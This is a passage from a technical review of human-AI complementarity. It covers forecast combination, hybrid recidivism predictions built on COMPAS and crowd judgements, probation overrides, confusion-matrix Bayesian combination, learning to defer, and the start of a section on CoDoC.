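Majority voting relies on the voters making their errors independently. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, two doctors are each right 70% of the time, and all three err independently. The vote differs from the algorithm's answer only when both doctors oppose it. They rightly outvote it in 20% × 70% × 70% = 9.8% of cases and wrongly outvote it in 80% × 30% × 30% = 7.2%, so the vote is right 82.6% of the time. If the doctors are right only 60% of the time, they rightly outvote the algorithm in 7.2% of cases and wrongly outvote it in 12.8%, so accuracy falls to 74.4%. If two doctors with 70% accuracy trained together and always give the same answer, they win every vote, and accuracy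 is 70% regardless of what the algorithm predicts.

Following the more confident source works only if confidence indicates who is right. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this with four language models on thousands of forecasting questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. The language models' stated confidence predicted when they would beat the existing forecast no better than guessing (AUC 0.46 to 0.50). Their past record against the same kind of forecast predicted this better (AUC 0.68), but using that record goes beyond a fixed rule.

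### When nobody knows how good the algorithm is

People often have to decide how far to trust an algorithm before they have any outcomes to check it against. Byun and Wilder (2026) study this situation in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. Their example is a scientist who can ask a language model to forecast the results of any number of experiments but can run only a few. She soon learns how the model's forecasts compare with her own, but she needs experimental results to learn how accurate either set is. Byun and Wilder assume that she knows how her own forecasts relate to the truth but not how the model's do.

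They ask when she can find a rule that beats her own judgement for every level of AI quality she considers possible. Such a rule would guarantee augmentation, though not complementarity.

A forecaster can use an AI's predictions to improve her own if they rise and fall with the truth by at least some known amount and the AI's errors are not positively correlated with hers. She can shift her forecast slightly up if the AI's is higher than hers would have led her to expect, and slightly down if it is lower. The shift has to be small enough to help even if the AI's predictions track the truth only by that minimum amount.

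If the errors may be positively correlated, the largest gain that she can be sure of is

(δu − γ)² ÷ V,

provided that δu is larger than γ. If it isn't, no positive weight on the AI is safe. Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers possible (a covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations). The share of the variation in the truth that her own forecasts leave unexplained is u, the highest possible covariance between the two sources' errors is γ, and V is the variance of the AI's predictions.

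Suppose that the truth and the AI's predictions both have a variance of 1, that a person's forecasts explain half of the variation in the truth, and that the AI's correlation with the truth is at least 0.4. Her squared error without the AI is 0.5. If their errors are uncorrelated, she can be sure of reducing it by (0.4 × 0.5)² = 0.04, or 8%. An error correlation of 0.22 makes γ equal to 0.1 and cuts the guaranteed gain to 0.01, or 2%, and a correlation of 0.44 removes the guarantee. The better her forecasts are, the smaller u is, so less shared error is needed to remove the guarantee.

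Byun and Wilder prove that if she knew the AI's true quality, any AI whose predictions carry information beyond hers would help, though it might need a negative weight, as in the last row of the table on sales forecasts. Without that knowledge, she can't tell whether to move towards the AI's prediction or away from it when they disagree. Byun and Wilder derive a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment, where the safe rule overrides the person only when even a pessimistic estimate of the AI's quality supports doing so.

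Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations in two real datasets. The errors of human forecasters and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions drawn from prediction markets and public data. The correlation was 0.22 between human forecasters and the smaller GPT-5-mini on predictions of the effects found in 43 social-science survey experiments. A correlation of 0.96 would leave almost no room for a guaranteed gain from combining forecasts.

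The ForecastBench figure is hard to trust, however, because the human forecasts behind it have a Brier score of 0.514, twice as bad as answering 50% to every question. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public and 0.096 for that of superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier tournaments. Medians are usually more accurate than individual forecasts, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. In their appendix, Byun and Wilder describe the data as expert forecasts on 181 questions and do not comment on the high error.

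One of their experiments adds to the doubt. They instructed GPT-5 to give an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, and its Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.451 to 0.216. Deliberately unreasonable answers should not be twice as good as sincere ones. A likely explanation is that the analysis matched some forecasts with the wrong outcomes, or with outcomes coded in reverse, though nothing in the paper confirms this. Such a mistake would also inflate the error correlation, because a wrong outcome makes both forecasters look wrong in the same direction.

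Error correlations for yes-or-no events can be high even when the data are sound. If two people each assign random probabilities between 40% and 60% to a series of coin tosses, their forecasts are unrelated. But both are about 50 percentage points too low on every head and too high on every tail, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.99. The 0.96 correlation between people's errors and GPT-5's is therefore poor evidence that they make the same mistakes. Neither the mathematical results nor the findings on the survey experiments depend on it.

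In those experiments, the raw human forecasts had a squared error of 0.0104. Recalibrating them, which needs no AI, halved it to 0.0052. Adding GPT-5-mini's forecasts by the cautious rule reduced the error by about another 3%. The contrarian instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it also changed the error correlation from 0.22 to −0.34, and the reduction grew to about 6%. The theory predicts this improvement, but with only 43 experiments the difference could be luck. This was also the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset in which the correlation became negative.

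Past data may not be a reliable guide to the right weights either. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the human and AI forecasts on all but one of the survey topics and applied them to the topic left out. These weights did as well as weights fitted on the topic itself for experiments on transgender rights, but their squared error was about six times as high for experiments on immigration attitudes.

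### How averaging has done in practice

Simple combinations of people and models have a good record in some business forecasting. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared managers with simple statistical models in five forecasting situations, and the combination beat both in all five. On average, it explained nine percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better single source, a relative gain of 16%. This complementarity led them to examine the rule of thumb in their subtitle, "50% Model + 50% Manager". However, the nine points come from cross-validated model analyses, so they don't measure what equal weights alone would achieve.

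The conditions probably favoured combining the model's forecasts with the manager's. A simple sales model leaves out much that a manager may know, such as a competitor's plans, so the two err for different reasons. In Meehl's comparisons, by contrast, the clinician and the formula had the same data, which made them more likely to share errors.

Mixed groups of people and language models can benefit in a similar way. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 members outperformed both all-human and all-AI groups. Individually, the people were less accurate than the models, but their answers varied more. Because the comparison is between groups, it doesn't show whether the mixed groups outperformed their own best members.

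In two other recent studies, averaging did not beat the best single source. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, blended the mean forecast of four language models with the price on a prediction market, which already pools the views of many traders. The market alone scored best, with a Brier score of 0.176. The models' mean scored 0.219, an equal blend 0.189, and a blend with 20% weight on the models 0.179. These scores imply a mean squared gap of about 0.034 between the two sets of forecasts. That is less than the 0.043 difference in their scores, so by the check described earlier, no positive weight on the models would have improved on the market.

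In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and 20 language models forecast how well new ventures would do. Combining the best person with the best model gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real results, lower than the model's own. None of the larger groups beat that model either. This is a severe test of combining forecasts, because the best model was known only after the results were in. Someone choosing a single forecaster in advance might have picked a worse one, and averaging offers some protection against that.

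Tiwari and colleagues' results on forecasting questions fall between these successes and failures. On 4,974 questions, the best of their four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Adding the models to those forecasts, with weights fitted to earlier questions, still improved on the forecasts alone by 3.4%. On 1,173 later questions the gain was similar, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When the models were shown the existing forecast before answering, their own scores improved, but the gain from adding them fell by about half, probably because their answers moved towards that forecast.

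The fitted weights were also far from equal. The four models together received an average weight of 20% on the questions with the fewest traders or forecasters, and 3% on those with the most. An equal average beats the better source only when the weaker source's fitted weight is above 25%, so weighting the models and the existing forecasts equally would probably have been less accurate than using the existing forecasts alone.

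## Training a model on the errors of people and an algorithm

An institution that has kept human and algorithmic predictions and the true outcomes for past cases can fit a hybrid model instead of relying on a fixed rule. The model's inputs include the person's and the algorithm's predictions, and it learns from the cases that each got wrong. If doctors tend to be right about young patients and a classifier about old ones, the model can learn this and apply it to the next patient.

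In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) trained hybrid models on the errors of people and an algorithm in predicting whether police would arrest a defendant again within two years. The hybrid models improved the predictions by so little that the gain could have been due to chance. This was despite conditions that seemed promising, since the people and the algorithm were about equally accurate and disagreed on about a third of the defendants.

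### The defendants and the two predictions

The algorithm was COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many American courts use. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its inputs come from 137 questions that defendants answer after arrest, such as whether their parents have ever been to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The output is a score from 1 to 10. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that courts had by then used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders.

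The human predictions came from an experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from 7,214 in Broward County, Florida, and recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each defendant therefore received 20 predictions. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A second group did the same task but also saw the defendant's race.

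COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time. The majority vote of the 20 participants was right 67.0% of the time without information about race and 66.5% with it, and neither figure differs significantly from COMPAS's. Most participants did worse than the vote. Bansak (2018) reanalysed the data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, with a mean of 62%. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions was nearly as accurate as COMPAS.

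### How the hybrids worked

Tan and colleagues first gave each defendant a human risk score equal to half the number of people, out of 20, who predicted a new offence. They treated a score of 5 or more, from COMPAS or from people, as a prediction of rearrest. At that cut-off, COMPAS and people had similar accuracy and made similar numbers of false positives and false negatives.

They then sorted the defendants into eight cases, according to the two predictions and the outcome.

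| Case | COMPAS | People | New arrest | Who was right | Typical record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Yes | Both | 2 to 12 prior offences |
| 2 | Low | Low | No | Both | At most 1 prior offence, aged 24 to 48 |
| 3 | High | Low | Yes | COMPAS | No prior offences, aged 24 to 48 |
| 4 | Low | High | No | COMPAS | 2 to 5 prior offences |
| 5 | Low | High | Yes | People | Similar to case 4 |
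| 6 | High | Low | No | People | Similar to case 3 |
| 7 | High | High | No | Neither | No clear pattern |
| 8 | Low | Low | Yes | Neither | No clear pattern |

The descriptions in the last column come from clustering and a decision tree. Clustering groups defendants with similar records. The decision tree splits them with a series of questions, such as whether they have more than one prior offence, to predict which of the eight cases each defendant belongs to. If the tree could separate case 3 from case 6, a court would know when to believe a high COMPAS score that people disagree with.

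Tan and colleagues built three kinds of hybrid. The simplest was a weighted average of the human and COMPAS scores, with weights fitted to past outcomes. A direct hybrid predicted the outcome from both scores, the defendant's recorded features, and the age, sex and race of the participants. An indirect hybrid used the same inputs to predict which of the two scores was right, and adopted that score. For a defendant with a COMPAS score of 7 and a human score of 3, a direct hybrid might put the chance of rearrest at 45%, while an indirect one might choose the human score and so predict no rearrest.

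When COMPAS and people disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, the indirect hybrid needs as much information to choose the right source as it would need to predict the outcome itself. For example, if COMPAS predicts a new arrest and people do not, knowing that COMPAS is right is the same as knowing that the police will arrest the defendant again.

The direct and indirect hybrids were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained each model on a random 80% of the defendants, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits.

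### What the hybrids gained

The published shares give this joint error table:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.0% | 15.9% | 64.9% |
| People wrong | 16.2% | 18.9% | 35.1% |
| Total | 65.2% | 34.8% | 100% |

The total for people is about two points below the 67.0% that Dressel and Farid reported. The paper does not explain the gap, but one possible reason is that the cut-off counts a 10–10 tie as a prediction of rearrest.

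The oracle ceiling is 49.0% + 15.9% + 16.2% = 81.1%, or 15.9 points above COMPAS's accuracy. People and COMPAS were both wrong about 18.9% of the defendants, more than the 12.2% expected if their errors had been independent. Still, they disagreed about 32.1% of defendants, and COMPAS was right in only just over half of those cases. A rule that chose correctly in 70% of them would have raised overall accuracy to 71.5%.

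Choosing between the human and algorithmic predictions matters only when they differ, so Tan and colleagues trained and tested one set of models only on defendants for whom the two disagreed. The table shows the AUCs for the version in which participants did not know the defendant's race, with the standard deviation across the ten splits.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Direct hybrid: features and both scores | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
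| Features and human score | 0.59 ± 0.07 |
| Indirect hybrid | 0.56 ± 0.09 |
| Human score alone | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Random choice between the two scores | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| Features alone | 0.52 ± 0.07 |
| Weighted average of the two scores | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| COMPAS alone | 0.49 ± 0.06 |

The two scores have low AUCs because each source is right in about half of the disagreements, so neither can rank these defendants much better than guessing. The weighted average also does badly, because when one score is high and the other is low, the average is usually in the middle. The direct hybrid has the best result, but adding COMPAS to the features and the human score raises the AUC by only 0.01.

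Even 0.60 overstates how useful the direct hybrid would have been for yes-or-no predictions. It wrongly predicted a new arrest for 44% of the defendants whom police did not rearrest, and failed to predict one for 45% of those whom they did. The published error rates imply that police rearrested about 44% of the defendants in this group, so the hybrid was right about 56% of the time, as often as someone who predicted "no new arrest" for everyone.

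The results for all 1,000 defendants were similar. The best hybrid, a weighted average, had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the human score and 0.71 for COMPAS. The oracle reached 0.85. Choosing at random between COMPAS and the score from people who knew the defendant's race gave 0.73, so fitting the weights to past outcomes improved on random choice by only about 0.01.

### Why there was so little to learn

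Tan and colleagues trained models to predict the COMPAS and human scores from the recorded features, to find out what drove each score. The number of prior offences mattered most for both, followed by age. People gave more weight than COMPAS to prior offences and to whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

People and COMPAS were usually both right when a defendant's record pointed clearly to high or low risk. Defendants whom both correctly called high risk had 7.9 prior offences on average, and those whom both correctly called low risk had 0.34. They disagreed about defendants with less clear-cut records, and there the defendants whom COMPAS judged correctly were much like those whom people judged correctly. Police rearrested about 41% of defendants when only COMPAS predicted high risk and about 46% when only people did, so it made little difference which source predicted high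 risk. The type of charge helped somewhat to separate case 3 from case 6, but some of the decision trees could not distinguish them at all.

Two sources can disagree often even when neither has information that the other lacks. Suppose one judge predicts a new arrest for anyone with at least two prior offences, and another for anyone with at least five. They disagree about every defendant with two, three or four. One of them is right each time, so the joint error table shows both an opportunity and a risk, although both judges use the same fact with different thresholds. Some of the disagreement in the Florida data is probably of this kind. People correctly identified 68% of the defendants whom police rearrested, compared with 62% for COMPAS, but correctly cleared only 64% of the others, compared with 69% for COMPAS.

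The participants also could not have noticed a broken leg, because they never met the defendants and saw only a few recorded facts. COMPAS did have extra information, from its 137 questions, but this made little difference. The human score may have helped slightly, since adding it to the features raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.59. If that improvement is real, it may reflect general knowledge about what a record means, such as which crimes people tend to repeat. A model trained on about 260 disagreements could easily miss such patterns, but one trained on much more data could learn them without human judgements.

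A recent analysis of the same 1,000 defendants also suggests that people and models relied on much the same evidence. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule in which one person and a model predict independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. The rule would be right about 70% of the time if people were right 62% of the time, the model were right 68% of the time and all errors were independent. On the real rearrest predictions, it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 percentage points and needed 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the model alone. People agreed slightly more with the model than with each other on rearrest, whereas in the study's other five datasets they agreed more with each other.

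### Would more data or cleaner outcomes have helped?

Tan and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the small gains: too few defendants, noisy outcomes, limits on what anyone could predict from the available information, and the participants' lack of expertise. Each implies a different result if someone repeated the study under better conditions.

If the sample was too small, repeating the study with more defendants should produce a clearer gain, and perhaps a larger one. Each test group contained only about 64 disagreements, so the AUC of random guesses would vary by about 0.07 by chance. Reducing that variation to 0.01 would require about 3,400 disagreements in the test group, which means human predictions for more than 10,000 defendants. A modest benefit is still possible, but a strong and simple pattern in the disagreements would probably have shown up.

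More data would also improve the algorithm that the hybrid has to beat. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary statistical model on the other 6,214 defendants in the Florida data, without using any human predictions. It correctly classified 68% of the original 1,000 defendants, slightly more than COMPAS or the vote of 20 people.

The noisy-outcome explanation is based on the fact that an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. Random errors in the outcomes make every method look closer to guessing than it is, so cleaner data should widen the gap between a good hybrid and its sources. But the noise would have to be severe to hide a large gain. If a hybrid truly chose the right source in 70% of disagreements, 35% of the recorded outcomes would have to be wrong for it to appear right only 56% of the time (0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% =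 56%). Less noise could still make patterns harder to learn.

Systematic errors in arrest data could instead make a hybrid look better than it is. Tan and colleagues point out that heavier policing of poorer areas and of people of colour may lead to more arrests in those groups. A hybrid that learned this pattern would predict rearrest more accurately without being any better at predicting crime.

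### Would more information have helped?

The third explanation combines two possibilities, that the records contained too few facts and that reoffending is largely unpredictable. Adding facts should improve the predictions in the first case but make little difference in the second. Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this, in experiments with 645 participants who estimated probabilities instead of answering yes or no.

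The results for the original 1,000 defendants largely matched Dressel and Farid's. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback after each answer and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS. But people did worse in three other datasets. In one, they predicted violent rearrest, which happened to only 11% of the Florida defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, no better than predicting that nobody would be rearrested, but participants were right only 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. A hybrid could correct this by lowering all the estimates, but that would remove a human error without adding human knowledge to the algorithm.

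The other two datasets covered 311 people under correctional supervision in a midwestern state and 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern one. Some participants saw only basic facts such as age, sex and past arrests. Others saw scores on ten risk factors, including employment and substance use, written out as sentences. Lin and colleagues measured what share of the eventual reoffenders were in the half of each group that a source ranked as riskier. Random ranking would put 50% of them there.

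| Source, with the fuller information | Supervision group | Probation group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57% | 58% |
| Existing risk tool (LSI-R) | 62% | 74% |
| Lin and colleagues' own model | 66% | 80% |

The extra facts improved the rankings of Lin and colleagues' model but made little or no difference to people's rankings. So thin records, and not just unpredictability, probably limited what Tan and colleagues' hybrids could achieve. But giving people and the algorithm the same extra written facts would mostly help the algorithm, and might leave people with even less to contribute.

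There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Lin and colleagues scored participants individually, whereas Tan and colleagues pooled 20 answers for each defendant, which usually improves accuracy. Participants also knew only what they read in a written description, so the experiments don't show what someone would add after meeting the defendant.

### Would experts have done better?

If the problem was that the participants were untrained, professionals who meet the people they judge should be able to improve on a risk score. US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which assigns people to one of four risk levels based on 15 factors, and they can override the level if they think it is wrong.

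*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 259,571 people under federal supervision. Officers had overridden the risk assessment tool for 10.6% of them, nearly always to raise the risk level, and the adjusted levels predicted rearrest less well than the original ones. About half of the overrides followed official policies, mostly one on sex offences, so this is not a pure test of the officers' judgement.

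An earlier study of 58,524 assessments, which Cohen and colleagues review, compared people whose level officers had changed with others who had started at the same level. Both groups reoffended at similar rates. If officers had been picking out the more dangerous people, those they moved up should have reoffended more often. Closer supervision may have prevented some of their crimes, hiding the officers' ability to identify them. The officers had also seen the tool's rating first, so their overrides don't show what they would have predicted independently.

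Judges may also use less private information in their decisions than one would expect. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate model for each magistrate who handled misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. Small formulas based on court data could generally reproduce the magistrates' decisions, which leaves limited room for the influence of anything they noticed in the courtroom. The remaining differences between the formulas and the decisions could reflect insight or noise. As an example of noise, Alur and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eren and Mocan, which found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

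The emergency doctors in the study by Alur and colleagues are the best counterexample. They had examined their patients and knew things the bleeding score left out, although adding their decisions to a statistical model improved its predictions only slightly.

Tan and colleagues wanted to repeat their test with judges in real courts. Berger and colleagues' 2026 analysis reused the original participants' answers, so it did not do this. In a proper repeat, professionals who have met the defendants would record their own probabilities and reasons before seeing the algorithm's score.

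## Learning whom to trust in each case

Tan and colleagues gave both predictions to general-purpose models without specifying what patterns to look for. Two other families of methods build in more structure. Bayesian combination treats a person's answer as evidence, weighted according to past errors. Learning to defer trains an algorithm together with a rule that hands some cases to a person.

### Turning a person's answer into a probability

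A classifier usually gives a probability, whereas a radiologist may just say "tear". To merge the two, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use a confusion matrix, which records how often a person gives each answer for each true condition. Suppose that a radiologist has this record:

| | Says "tear" | Says "no tear" |
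|---|---|---|
| Patients with a tear | 80% | 20% |
| Patients without a tear | 30% | 70% |

The classifier gives a new patient a 40% chance of a tear, and the radiologist says "tear". Out of 1,000 patients like this one, 400 have a tear, and the radiologist says "tear" for 320 of them. The radiologist also says "tear" for 180 of the 600 who have no tear. So 320 of the 500 "tear" answers are right, and the combined probability is 64%. If the radiologist had said "no tear", the probability would have been 16%, because 80 of the 500 patients with that answer have a tear.

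In general, when the person gives answer i, the probability that the truth is j is

φᵢⱼmⱼ ÷ Σₖ φᵢₖmₖ,

where φᵢⱼ is how often the person says i when the truth is j, and mⱼ is the classifier's probability for j. The sum runs over all possible answers k.

For yes-or-no questions, this formula amounts to a rule for choosing between the two answers. With the figures above, the combined answer matches the radiologist's when the classifier's probability is between about 27% and 78%, and the classifier's otherwise.

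The formula needs calibrated probabilities. Kerrigan and colleagues made a classifier's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its answers or accuracy. The combination's error rate approached the classifier's when the classifier was overconfident, because the formula then gave the person's answer little weight, and approached the person's when the classifier was underconfident. They therefore calibrate the classifier before combining its output with a person's answers.

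The formula also assumes that, once the truth is known, the person's errors are unrelated to the classifier's output. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that this assumption allows a single confusion matrix to describe the person in every case. It fails if the scans that are hard for the classifier are also hard for the radiologist. Suppose that, among patients to whom the classifier gives a 40% chance of a tear, the radiologist says "tear" for 70% of those with a tear and 55% of those without. The true probability after a "tear" answer is then 280 ÷ 610, or 46%, but the formula still gives 64%.

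Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images that online workers had labelled. It achieved complementarity on both.

| Error rate | Person | Classifier | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small pictures of animals and vehicles) | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet-16H (distorted photographs) | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

Ten labelled images were enough to fit a useful combination because the method starts from the assumptions that people are mostly right and that classifiers tend to be overconfident. However, both tests used everyday pictures, on which people's errors were only weakly related to the classifiers' errors. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that other tasks may not show the same gains.

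### How similar in accuracy the two must be

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimates the correlation between people's scores and classifiers' scores instead of assuming independence. In the study, 145 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person's scores and a classifier's, and about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers.

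Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a classifier together beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This is a different test from beating the better single source, but their formula is informative about both. Let a be a source's skill, meaning how far its score for the correct label tends to stand above its scores for the wrong ones, relative to the noise. If a person has skill a₁, a classifier has skill a₂ and their correlation is ρ, the accuracy of the best combination rises with

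(a₁² + a₂² − 2ρa₁a₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

The researchers set the correlation at 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two classifiers. At these values, the formula implies that the mixed pair outperforms the other two only if the person's skill is between 0.72 and 1.27 times the classifier's. If the person and the classifier were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between 0.41 and 2.06. In the experiments, mixed pairs also did better only within a fairly narrow band.

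For a single source, the corresponding quantity is the square of its skill. If the weaker source has 0.8 times the skill of the stronger one, combining them raises this quantity 19% above the stronger source's value when their correlation is 0.4, but not at all when it is 0.8. As with the sales forecasts, there is no gain when the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker source's skill to the stronger's.

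Confidence ratings improved accuracy considerably. On the noisiest photographs, a combination that used only the two labels was right 63.6% of the time. Adding people's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the classifiers' confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. Using both and correcting for the labels that each source tended to confuse raised it to 74.8%.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in 2018. A classifier answers some cases, and a rule called the rejector hands the others to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error rate of the whole system, or system loss, as

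L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Here x is the recorded data, y the truth, h(x) the classifier's answer and m the person's. The rejector r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the classifier answers it. 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. A case therefore counts as an error only if the answer used for it is wrong.

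The best rejector defers to the person whenever the person's chance of being right, given x, is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's most likely answer. The person may be using private information that the rejector never receives, but the rejector only has to predict from x how likely the person is to be right.

The system loss also changes which classifier is best. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients are young and half are old, and that the doctor is much better with the young ones. The clinic can choose between two classifiers:

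| Accuracy | Young patients | Old patients | Alone | With the doctor taking the young patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | – |
| Classifier A | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Classifier B | 60% | 92% | 76.0% | 93.5% |

Classifier B is the least accurate of the three on its own, but it forms a better team with the doctor than A does. Its many errors on young patients don't affect the team's accuracy, because the doctor sees those patients. Ordinary training would count these errors and select A.

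Specialising matters most when the model is simple, because a flexible enough classifier might do well on both groups. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) compare training the classifier and rejector jointly with training the classifier first and the rejector afterwards. They prove that the worst-case advantage of joint training shrinks as the classifier becomes more complex relative to the rejector. Deferring to a person can still help when the classifier is very flexible, but training the classifier with that person in mind matters less.

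Training cannot minimise the system loss directly, because a small change to a model's parameters usually changes none of its answers. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" to the list of possible answers and minimise a substitute loss. Training raises the score of the true answer in every case, and also raises the score of "defer" in cases that the person got right. They prove that minimising this loss leads to the best classifier and rejector if the models are flexible enough and the data plentiful. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) also trained the two parts together, but used a different substitute loss from Madras and colleagues, which later researchers found hard to optimise in practice.

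### When routing can beat both sources

In the clinic example, routing works because each side is better with one group and the rejector can tell the groups apart. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that complementarity requires similar conditions. They divide cases into kinds and assume that, within each kind, the combination's error lies between the person's and the algorithm's. Complementarity is then impossible if one side is at least as good as the other on every kind, or if the combination gives the person the same weight on every kind.

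In both examples, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally common kinds of patient. The figures are average errors, measured in grades. For each kind of patient, the more accurate grader gets 75% of the weight.

| | Doctor | Algorithm | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example 1:** first kind | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
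| **Example 2:** first kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor's and the algorithm's averages are the same in both examples, but only the second shows complementarity, because the contrast between the two kinds is sharper. In general, when the algorithm is better on average, the combination beats it if

(H − A) × average of w < covariance of w with (a − h).

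H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, h and a are their errors on a particular kind of case, and w is the person's weight. The left side is the loss from relying on a source that is worse on average, and the right side is the gain from relying on it in the right cases. The loss is 0.125 in both examples, while the gain is 0.100 in the first and 0.175 in the second.

The theorem about constant weights applies to methods that choose between two answers, such as learning to defer. Averaging numbers, as with the sales forecasts, can still improve accuracy because opposite errors can cancel and leave the average closer to the truth than either forecast.

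Routing can help even when the same cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for both people and the algorithm, as long as the gap in accuracy between them varies from case to case. Tan and colleagues' indirect hybrid was also a router, but there was little such variation for it to use.

Donahue and colleagues also prove that a combination that beats both the person and the algorithm cannot improve on the person for every kind of case. In the second example, the average error for the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If these patients belong mostly to one ethnic group, that group is worse off than when the doctor worked alone. A router that sent all of them to the doctor would avoid this harm, but their average error would stay at 0.35.

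### Why a good router is hard to train

Training requires a person's answer and the true outcome for the same cases. A hospital may have thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses but few that a particular radiologist has read independently, and a new radiologist may have different strengths. The staged approach has an advantage because it can train the classifier on all the scans and use the scarce human answers only for the rejector.

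Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, reduce this burden further. They use an existing classifier to compute a set of plausible labels for each image that includes the true one with a chosen probability. If the set has one label, they accept it. If it has several, they send the image to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. When data were scarce, this method maintained accuracy using up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert than the usual methods.

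Their tests show how much the field relies on simulated experts. No person had labelled the 50,000 training images in one of their datasets, so they generated answers from the error patterns of people who had labelled other images. For the other dataset, of skin lesions, they created nine artificial experts. The weakest was right 14.29% of the time, no better than guessing among the seven diagnoses. Mozannar and Sontag also used synthetic experts for chest X-rays. Whoever designs an artificial expert decides where it is strong, so the design itself may create the differences between expert and algorithm that routing needs. Real radiologists may not differ from an algorithm so neatly.

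Even with perfect data, finding the best pair of rules can be computationally hard. If a straight line can separate healthy patients from sick ones, standard methods will find it quickly. Learning to defer requires a second line, which separates the person's cases from the classifier's. The two lines are hard to find together because the best classifier depends on which cases it handles, and the best division of cases depends on the classifier. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proves that even if some pair of lines would make no errors, no efficient method can always find a pair that does even slightly better than coin-tossing. The proof relies on the standard assumption that NP and RP differ. This is a worst-case result, and the paper also offers an exact method for moderately sized problems. Still, a router may perform poorly because the search failed, even though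 a better pair of lines exists.

### CoDoC and the limits of past data

The strongest positive result comes from CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI and does not need the images. It uses past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, to learn the scores at which clinicians are more reliable than the AI.

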